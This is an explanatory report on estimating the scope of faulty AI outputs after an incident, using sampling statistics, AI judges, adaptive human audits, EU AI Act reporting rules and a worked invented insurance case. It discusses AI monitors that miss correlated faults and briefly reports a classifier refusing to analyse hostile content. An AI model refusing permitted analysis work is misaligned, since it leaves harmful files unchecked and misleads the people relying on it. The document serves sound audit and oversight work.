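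Reading more unflagged conversations would have settled much of this. If people had read 1,000 of them and found ten missed cases, the range for the whole collection would have been about 230 to 870. The study used a single reader for the flagged conversations to spare others from disturbing material. That is a good reason, but it applies less to the unflagged conversations, since nearly all of them are harmless.

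Another 1,436 conversations dropped out because their images were no longer available, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. Deleted images may well have been worse than average. Counting all 1,436 as faults, as auditors do with missing documents, would raise the confirmed rate from 3.05% to 5.8%.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* also combines AI labels on everything with human labels on a random part, but it doesn't sort the outputs into flagged and unflagged groups first. In the form given by *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the estimate is

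human rate in the sample + λ × (AI rate in all outputs − AI rate in the sample).

Suppose an AI judge flags 560 of the clinics' 7,000 checkable notes, or 8.0%. Staff read a random 500 and find 21 faulty notes, or 4.2%. The judge had flagged 42 of the same 500, or 8.4%. Because flagged notes are slightly overrepresented in the sample, faulty notes probably are too, so the formula lowers the estimate. With λ = 1, the result is 4.2 + (8.0 − 8.4) = 3.8%, or 266 notes.

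The judge's bias cancels out because a judge that flags twice as many notes as it should does so in both the sample and the frame. But a bad judge can still add noise that makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the true failure rate is 4%, and the judge misses 20% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of good notes. With λ = 1, the clinics would need about 42% more human checks to get the same precision as they would by ignoring the judge.

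The refined version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here the best value is about 0.39, which gives an estimate of 4.0% and needs about 29% fewer checks than an estimate that ignores the judge. Like the score adjustment in the financial audits, λ falls to about zero if the judge's flags are unrelated to the faults. That makes PPI++ a fairly safe default when nobody knows how good the judge is.

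### Several judges and adaptive human audits

Prediction-powered inference chooses the outputs for human checking purely at random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) describes AAELI, a method that also decides which outputs people should check. Several AI judges score every output as it comes in. AAELI then picks some at random for a person to check, with a higher probability where past checks suggest that the human verdict is hard to predict. It corrects for the unequal probabilities, as ATLAS does, and uses the checks so far to set how much to rely on the judges' scores. It produces a confidence sequence, so the investigator can stop at any time.

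In simulations with three judges and 10,000 items, AAELI needed an average of 620 human labels to narrow the range to 10 percentage points. The best competing method needed 734 and the worst 1,121. On Chatbot Arena, a real dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, AAELI needed about 870 labels, compared with 1,100 for the best competitor. The anytime guarantee held in the tests.

The tests also compared ways of choosing which outputs people check. AAELI's own rule needed about 10% fewer labels than random selection. Choosing outputs on which the judges were undecided worked about as well as random selection, and choosing those on which the judges disagreed with each other worked markedly worse. Judges can disagree about an easy case and agree on a wrong answer, so disagreement is an unreliable reason to call in a person, though many organizations would use it.

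AAELI allows the judges to be inaccurate, biased or dependent on each other. It assumes that every output has some chance of a human check, that the investigator knows this chance exactly, and that the human verdict is correct. It also assumes that the outputs come independently from a source that doesn't change. The clinics' notes, taken in date order, would break this assumption if the June update changed the failure rate. The clinics could largely fix this by first putting the saved notes in random order, as for an election audit.

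A bigger doubt is whether the published savings would apply to a rare fault like the clinics'. The simulated items had a true rate of 50%, where a range 10 points wide is informative, but the same range would be nearly useless for a fault in 4% of notes. Large weights could also slow the method down, as in the tests of model updates, because a faulty note with only a 5% chance of a human check would count as 20 faulty notes.

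### When the judge has the same blind spots

An AI judge is least useful when it misses the same errors as the system it is checking. An AI scribe may invent an examination because it fits well with the rest of the consultation, and a judge built on a similar model may accept it for the same reason. Using a model from another company helps, but perhaps not much. Gao and colleagues cite research showing that different language models often make highly correlated errors, so three judges that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

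In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor agents carrying out transactions, the judge recognized only about a fifth of the fault patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct the estimate for a batch like that, because it only rescales the flags a judge has raised. The study concludes that the true failure rate can't be inferred from such a judge's near-zero flag rate.

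A validation set can hide the problem if it is built from faults that people already knew about. Suppose 280 of the clinics' 7,000 notes are faulty. In 180 of them the invented examination is obvious, and the judge catches 95%. In the other 100 it reads like a natural summary of the patient's description, and the judge catches none. Staff test the judge on notes that patients complained about, all of the obvious kind, and measure a miss rate of 5%. They confirm 171 flagged notes, divide by 0.95 and report a total of 180. The arithmetic is correct, but the total omits the 100 patients whose notes contain the less obvious fault.

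A random sample of unflagged notes would expose the mistake. About 109 of the roughly 6,800 unflagged notes (1.6%) would be faulty, so a person who read 300 unflagged notes at random would expect to find about five faulty ones. The chance of finding none is below 1%. Gao and colleagues tested a similar failure by making all their simulated judges err together on about 8% of the items. The guarantee still held because it depends on the random human checks, not on the judges.

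The clinics should also hide the judge's verdict from the people who do those checks. A reviewer who sees "no fault found" at the top of a note may read it less carefully and pass the same plausible sentence. The clinics should mix flagged notes with unflagged ones so that the reviewer can't guess which is which.

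## A procedure for AI outputs, drawn from the cases and worked through with numbers

The clinics now have several ways to check their notes, but they still need to know what to do first and when to stop. The earlier cases offer little help with stopping, because most of those searches ended when the list ran out or when someone fixed the system.

| Case | What triggered the search | How investigators set the frame | Sample or census | When it stopped | What it missed |
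|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hepatitis C lookback | Donors testing positive | Those donors' earlier donations | Attempted census | After following each component as far as records allowed | About 70% of infections, from components that never entered the search |
| Waymo and school buses | Monitoring and police citations | Cars with the suspect software versions | All 3,067 cars | When the update was in place | Violations after the update |
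| Immensa | Conflicting home and PCR tests | The laboratory's government tests | Neither; a comparison of totals | When testing there ended | Which negative results were wrong |
| Michigan | Successful appeals and political pressure | Fraud findings up to August 2015 | Census, group by group | At the end of the list | Later findings by staff |
| Anthropic, 2025 | User complaints | Server records of misrouted requests | Count of exposed requests | At the fix or rollback | How many answers were wrong |
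| Butler Snow | Opposing lawyers | Five lawyers' filings in certain courts | Census | At the end of the set | Any errors in other filings |
| Grok | Sexualized images on X | Grok's public posts | Random sample in one study | At 20,000 images | Private images, and where most of the public ones were |

How to search depends partly on whether the fault's cause left a trace in the records. When the cause is an infected donor, a software release or a lawyer's use of ChatGPT, an investigator can often list the earlier items it may have affected before examining any of them. The researchers studying Grok had no such record, so they had to classify the images. A traceable cause makes a search much less work, but people may then stop after checking only the items explained by that cause, as happened in the English lookback.

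The right method also depends on whether the organization needs a total or has to find each affected person. A Medicare provider can repay an estimated sum, but Michigan had to clear people by name. Most organizations with a harmful AI fault will need both. They can use random samples to learn where the faults are concentrated, then check every output there.

### What AI incident guidance says about scope

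Published guidance on AI incidents generally tells organizations to establish the scope of a failure but doesn't explain how. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* divides the response into three stages. In the first hour, responders block inputs known to cause harm, filter outputs or restrict access. Over the first 24 hours, they use automated pattern analysis to extend those measures to related variants. The third stage, correcting the model or the wider system, takes days or weeks. A Microsoft blog post adds that the 24-hour stage covers thousands of related items, too many to review by hand.

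Pattern analysis of this kind is a targeted search, so it doesn't give a failure rate for the remaining outputs. Microsoft also recommends a watch period after each stage, with explicit criteria for ending it, because one clean test proves little when a system's answers vary. Microsoft doesn't suggest how many clean outputs would be enough.

Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Plan Form*, a template from the state's data governance office, has fields for the number of individuals affected and the duration of the incident. If the clinics had found 12 faulty notes in a sample of 300, they could reasonably enter 12, 280 or "unknown" for the number affected. The answer would be much easier to interpret if the form also had fields for the number of outputs checked, how staff chose them and the range the result supports.

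IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, an undated article from an association of privacy professionals, recommends determining the extent of the harm during containment, and later looking for related errors in the same system and for affected systems upstream and downstream. This is good advice about where to look, but the article doesn't discuss how many outputs to check. It also recommends measuring normal performance before anything goes wrong. Investigators could then compare the faulty period with that baseline, as officials compared Immensa's results with the positive rate they expected.

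### What the EU AI Act requires

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score credit or price life and health insurance, to record events automatically (Article 12). The *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, and the *deployer*, the organization using it, must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). That minimum would be too short for a fault like Michigan's, which lasted nearly two years. A provider that has reason to think its system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform deployers (Article 20).

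These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2, 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the examples above, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

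A separate article, *Article 73* (in the online copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu), covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

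It is unclear when providers will have to start reporting. The amended list of dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives no later date for Article 73, so Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed to December 2027 or later, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until then. Providers that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will mostly report to the EU's AI Office, which can order them to keep relevant data and documents.

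The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says deployers should inform the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident. It also says that modifying log files can count as altering the system if it makes the sequence of events harder to reconstruct. The guidance has no legal force of its own, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the Omnibus.

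Under the draft guidance, a provider may need to know how many other outputs are faulty, although Article 73 doesn't require it to estimate the number. The guidance treats a breach of fundamental rights as reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale. A provider that has confirmed one discriminatory decision can't tell whether the breach meets that test until it has checked other decisions.

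### An invented insurance case

The rest of this section follows an invented case from the first bad output to the fix. An insurer uses an AI tool to summarize claim files for the staff who decide claims. The tool has written 400,000 summaries over 22 months. In November, a woman appeals the refusal of her claim, and her lawyer notices that the summary of her file, which is the index output, mentions an earlier back injury. Her doctor's letter, which the insurer had scanned, says she has no history of back injury.

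### 1. Preserve the logs

The insurer stops automatic deletion and saves the claim files, the summaries and the related logs. It can switch off the tool immediately, but it should ask the vendor to keep a copy of the current version before changing anything. Investigators will need that version to test the cause and, later, the fix.

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) lists the minimum records an organization should keep for investigating AI security incidents: the prompts, the outputs, the tools the system used, its searches for information, and the identity of the user or system behind each request. To investigate scope, the insurer also needs to know which software version wrote each summary so that it can divide the summaries into lots reliably. It needs a record of where each summary went as well, because otherwise it may not know whose claim a faulty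 summary affected.

These logs contain medical details, so keeping them creates a privacy risk. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend strict access controls, limited retention and masking where feasible. The insurer should set the retention period before an incident, because it can't preserve logs it has already deleted.

### 2. Write the fault definition

Under the insurer's rule, a summary counts as a failure if it states a medical fact about the claimant that the documents in the file do not support. Two reviewers try the rule on the same 30 summaries and settle their disagreements before the main check begins. After that, the rule stays fixed.

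The rule does not address the cause. Unlike Butler Snow, the insurer has its reviewers record all errors and sort them by likely cause afterward.

### 3. List the possible causes

Each possible cause implies a different set of exposed summaries. Writing these down early shows which checks could tell the causes apart.

| Possible cause | Summaries exposed | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scan-reading software, replaced on June 3, drops words | Files with scanned letters since June 3 | The same errors, equally common before June 3 |
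| The language model invents medical history | All 400,000 | Errors only in files with scanned letters |
| Mailroom staff put letters in the wrong files | Files from that mailroom, whatever the date | Correct letters in the affected files |

In the index case, the correct letter is in the file, but the saved text from the scan-reading software lacks the word "no", so the new software is the most likely cause. The other causes could still explain errors in other cases, so the insurer keeps them on the list.

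### 4. Divide the summaries into lots

The suspect lot contains the 20,000 summaries written since June 3 for files with scanned letters. A related lot contains the other 80,000 summaries written since that date. The remaining 300,000 date from before the change.

More lots would allow a more precise search, but each one needs its own sample. The insurer should separate lots only when a suspected cause could affect them differently, or when a fault in one would do much more harm.

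### 5. Search near the index output

Staff next read 50 summaries from the same week as the index output, all of files with scanned letters, and find that 12 are faulty. The check takes about a day. Its result supports the suspected cause and gives the insurer 12 more claims to correct.

The 12 faults go on the correction list but not into the estimate. If staff had found none, the insurer would have had reason to look harder at the other causes.

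An AI classifier can help with this search. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a model's safety rules may make it refuse to analyze hostile content, and something similar could happen with violent or sexual material. The insurer should have a person review any file the classifier refuses to process, rather than count it as clean.

### 6. Sample every lot at random

The insurer draws a random sample from each lot, including the ones it doesn't suspect. It mixes the samples so that reviewers don't know which lot a summary comes from.

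| Lot | Summaries | Checked | Faulty | Estimated faulty summaries | Upper bound, at 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned letters, since June 3 | 20,000 | 200 | 38 | 3,800 | Not needed; staff will check all |
| Other files, since June 3 | 80,000 | 600 | 3 | 400 | 1,169 |
| All files, before June 3 | 300,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 738 |

In the suspect lot, 19% of the sampled summaries are faulty. That rate justifies checking all 20,000, so a more precise estimate would be of little use.

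For the other lots, the insurer can use the *Poisson distribution*, which describes counts of rare events. If a sample contains m faulty summaries on average, the chance of finding three or fewer is

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6).

If a sample is expected to contain m bad outputs, the chance of finding three or fewer falls to 2.5% when m is about 8.77, so the related lot's upper bound is 80,000 × 8.77 / 600 ≈ 1,169. The chance of finding none is e^(−m), which falls to 2.5% when m is about 3.69. The older lot's sample was clean, so its upper bound is 300,000 × 3.69 / 1,500 ≈ 738. An exact calculation gives slightly lower bounds.

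Adding the two bounds gives at most about 1,907 faulty summaries outside the suspect lot. Each bound has a 2.5% risk of being too low, so the chance that either is too low is at most 5%, which gives the total at least 95% confidence. Two 95% bounds would add up to 1,633, but that total would be guaranteed only at least 90% confidence.

By the same reasoning, using more lots means taking a larger sample from each. With ten lots, each bound would need 99.5% confidence to guarantee 95% overall. The bound for a clean sample would then be about 5.3/n instead of 3/n, so each lot would need a sample nearly 80% larger to get the same bound as at 95% confidence.

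The insurer shouldn't pool the samples from the two lots either. Pooling gives three faults in 2,100 checks, which scales up to 543 faulty summaries among the 380,000, but the separate estimates add up to 400. The pooled figure is too high because the insurer sampled the related lot more heavily.

If the reviewers miss a fifth of faults at random, the bound outside the suspect lot rises to 1,907 / 0.8 ≈ 2,384. Within the suspect lot, a full check that finds 3,800 faults would leave about 950 undetected. The insurer can estimate the miss rate by planting known faults among the summaries.

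At ten minutes each, the 2,300 checks take ten reviewers about five working days. A provider under a 15-day reporting deadline could therefore include bounds like these in its first report. Checking the whole suspect lot would take the same team about nine weeks.

### 7. Extend the search by a rule set beforehand

Before drawing the samples, the insurer writes down what it will do with the results:

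- If the upper bound on a lot's failure rate is above 5%, staff will check the whole lot.
- If a fault turns up outside the suspect lot, staff will trace its cause and check every summary that shares it.

The suspect lot is far above the 5% limit. The related lot's bound is about 1.5%, so it doesn't need a full check, but its three faults need an explanation. Suppose all three come from files where the claimant sent a photograph of a letter. The same software reads photographs, but the log doesn't class them as scans. Only 4,000 of the 80,000 files, or 5%, contain such a photograph. If photographs were unrelated to the fault, the chance that all three faulty files would contain one would be 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000.

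Staff then check all 4,000 and find 350 faulty summaries, including the three from the sample. The insurer can subtract these from the lot's original bound, leaving at most 819 in the other 76,000 files. The stated confidence would not hold for a new bound calculated from only the roughly 570 sampled files without photographs, because the insurer separated out those files after seeing where the faults were. All of them were clean, so that calculation would give 492. A fresh random sample from the 76,000 files could support a figure below 819.

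The insurer may also find 738 too high for the older lot. To lower that bound to 100, it needs about

3.69 × 300,000 / 100 ≈ 11,000 clean checks,

or roughly 9,500 more. Going from 100 to 10 would take around 85,000 clean checks in total, over a quarter of the lot.

Extending a clean sample this way doesn't add to the 2.5% risk, provided the insurer claims the lower bound only if every check is clean. If the lot had more than 738 faults, the insurer could claim the lower bound only after being wrong about the higher one. If a fault turns up, the bound of 738 still stands, but a lower one would need an anytime-valid method like those used in election audits.

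### When to stop

The yield of each further search falls quickly. This table uses the original lots and assumes that reviewers miss a fifth of faults.

| Next search | Summaries to check | Faults likely to turn up | Checks per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading of the suspect lot | 20,000 | 3,800 | 5 |
| Second reading of the summaries that passed | 16,200 | 760 | 21 |
| First reading of the related lot | 80,000 | 400 | 200 |
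| First reading of the older lot | 300,000 | At most 738 | At least 400 |

In the insurer's case, a second reading of the suspect lot finds faults almost ten times as efficiently as a first reading of the related lot, if the second reviewers catch most of what the first ones missed. They probably won't if both groups overlook the same subtle errors.

Severity then determines whether a low yield is worth the cost. Suppose a check costs $10, one faulty summary in ten leads to a wrong refusal, and a wrong refusal costs the claimant $5,000 on average. A first reading of the related lot would cost $800,000 and find about 40 wrong refusals, which together would cost claimants $200,000. But if only 6,000 claims in the lot ended in a refusal or a reduced payment, the insurer could check only those for $60,000 and find roughly the same 40.

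The older lot needs similar care, because if 20,000 of its summaries preceded a refusal, all 738 faults allowed by the bound could be among them. If a random sample of 1,500 of those refusals turned up no faults, the upper bound for the 20,000 would fall to 49, at the same 97.5% confidence for that bound alone.

Money is a poor basis for deciding when to stop searching if a fault could cause serious physical harm. If the clinics' scribe sometimes omitted a drug allergy, the clinics should be willing to check hundreds of notes for each omission they find, at least for patients still taking medication. A search can also stop too early if nobody has explained the faults already found. The insurer shouldn't stop because of the related lot's low failure rate before learning that photographs were involved.

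### 8. Notify the people affected

The insurer can start notifying people before it finishes the search. It can reopen each affected claim as soon as reviewers confirm the fault. It should also stop relying on any unchecked summary in the suspect lot, since about one in five is probably wrong. Staff can use the original files instead until the review is complete.

The insurer should also trace the error into refusal letters, reports to other insurers and later summaries of the same file, and record how many recipients it notified and how many replied.

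The insurer's public statement should separate confirmed faults from estimates. It could say that the insurer checked all 20,000 summaries in the suspect lot, give the number of faulty ones found, and add that a random sample puts the number in the other lots at no more than 1,907, with 95% confidence, if reviewers caught every fault. A statement that the insurer had "identified and corrected all affected summaries" would be false if reviewers had missed any or if the unchecked lots contained some.

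### 9. Verify the fix

The vendor now supplies corrected scan-reading software. The insurer processes about 900 files with scanned letters a week, so it could check a random sample of 299 of their summaries from the first week after the correction. If all are clean, the failure rate for such files that week was below 1%, at 95% confidence. The insurer can use this result to decide when to end the watch period, but it should repeat the check later in case the first week was unusual.

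It can also rerun files that previously produced faulty summaries, but it needs to run them through both the old and corrected versions. Because the tool's wording varies, some of those files would produce a correct summary the second time even without the fix. Suppose staff rerun 300 of them, and the corrected version gets 297 right while the old version gets 90 right. The fix then explains only the difference, about 207, so the 99% success rate overstates its effect. This is another reason to save the old version in step 1.

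The three remaining failures need an explanation too. They may come from a different cause that the scan-reading fault had hidden.

### When the logs are gone

Without the basic logs, an organization often cannot establish what happened in individual cases, but it may still be able to estimate the total and date the start. UKHSA estimated the number of wrong results from Immensa using two totals, and Waymo set its start date from a software release. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that an organization without these logs cannot establish what happened, when it started or how far it spread. The insurer can still learn some of this, depending on which record is missing.

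Suppose it never recorded which files contained scanned letters. It could still separate summaries by date, but the suspect and related lots would merge into one lot of 100,000 with a failure rate of about 4.2%. To find the affected people, staff would have to open all 100,000 files instead of 20,000. At ten minutes each, the extra 80,000 files would take about 13,300 hours. Checking each file only for a scanned letter would be faster, and a program could probably do it.

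Deleted source files are harder to replace. If the insurer no longer has the documents behind 60,000 of the older summaries, reviewers can sample only the other 240,000. If a sample of 1,500 contained no faults, the upper limit would be about 590 faulty summaries among the 240,000, but the sample would give no information about the other 60,000. The insurer could apply the same rate to all 300,000 and get 738 again, but only by assuming that the summaries with deleted sources are faulty no more often than the rest. It should report that assumption and also give the worst case, in which all 60,000 are faulty.

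Other people may still have copies. Doctors keep the letters they send, claimants keep refusal letters, and the vendor may have logs that the insurer deleted. The insurer could request documents for a random sample of the missing files, which would take far less effort than rebuilding all 60,000. If only half the doctors reply, the insurer should also report the missing replies, because an old or complicated file may be harder to replace and more likely to contain an error.

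Comparing outcomes can give a rough total. Suppose refusals of claims with scanned letters rose from 8% before June 3 to 11% afterward. On 20,000 claims, an increase of three percentage points is about 600 more refusals. A new policy or a change in the type of claim could explain some of the increase, so the insurer can check whether refusals also rose for claims without scanned letters. To find the people affected, the insurer could write to everyone whose claim it refused in the period, explain the fault and offer to reconsider the claim using a new copy of the doctor's letter.
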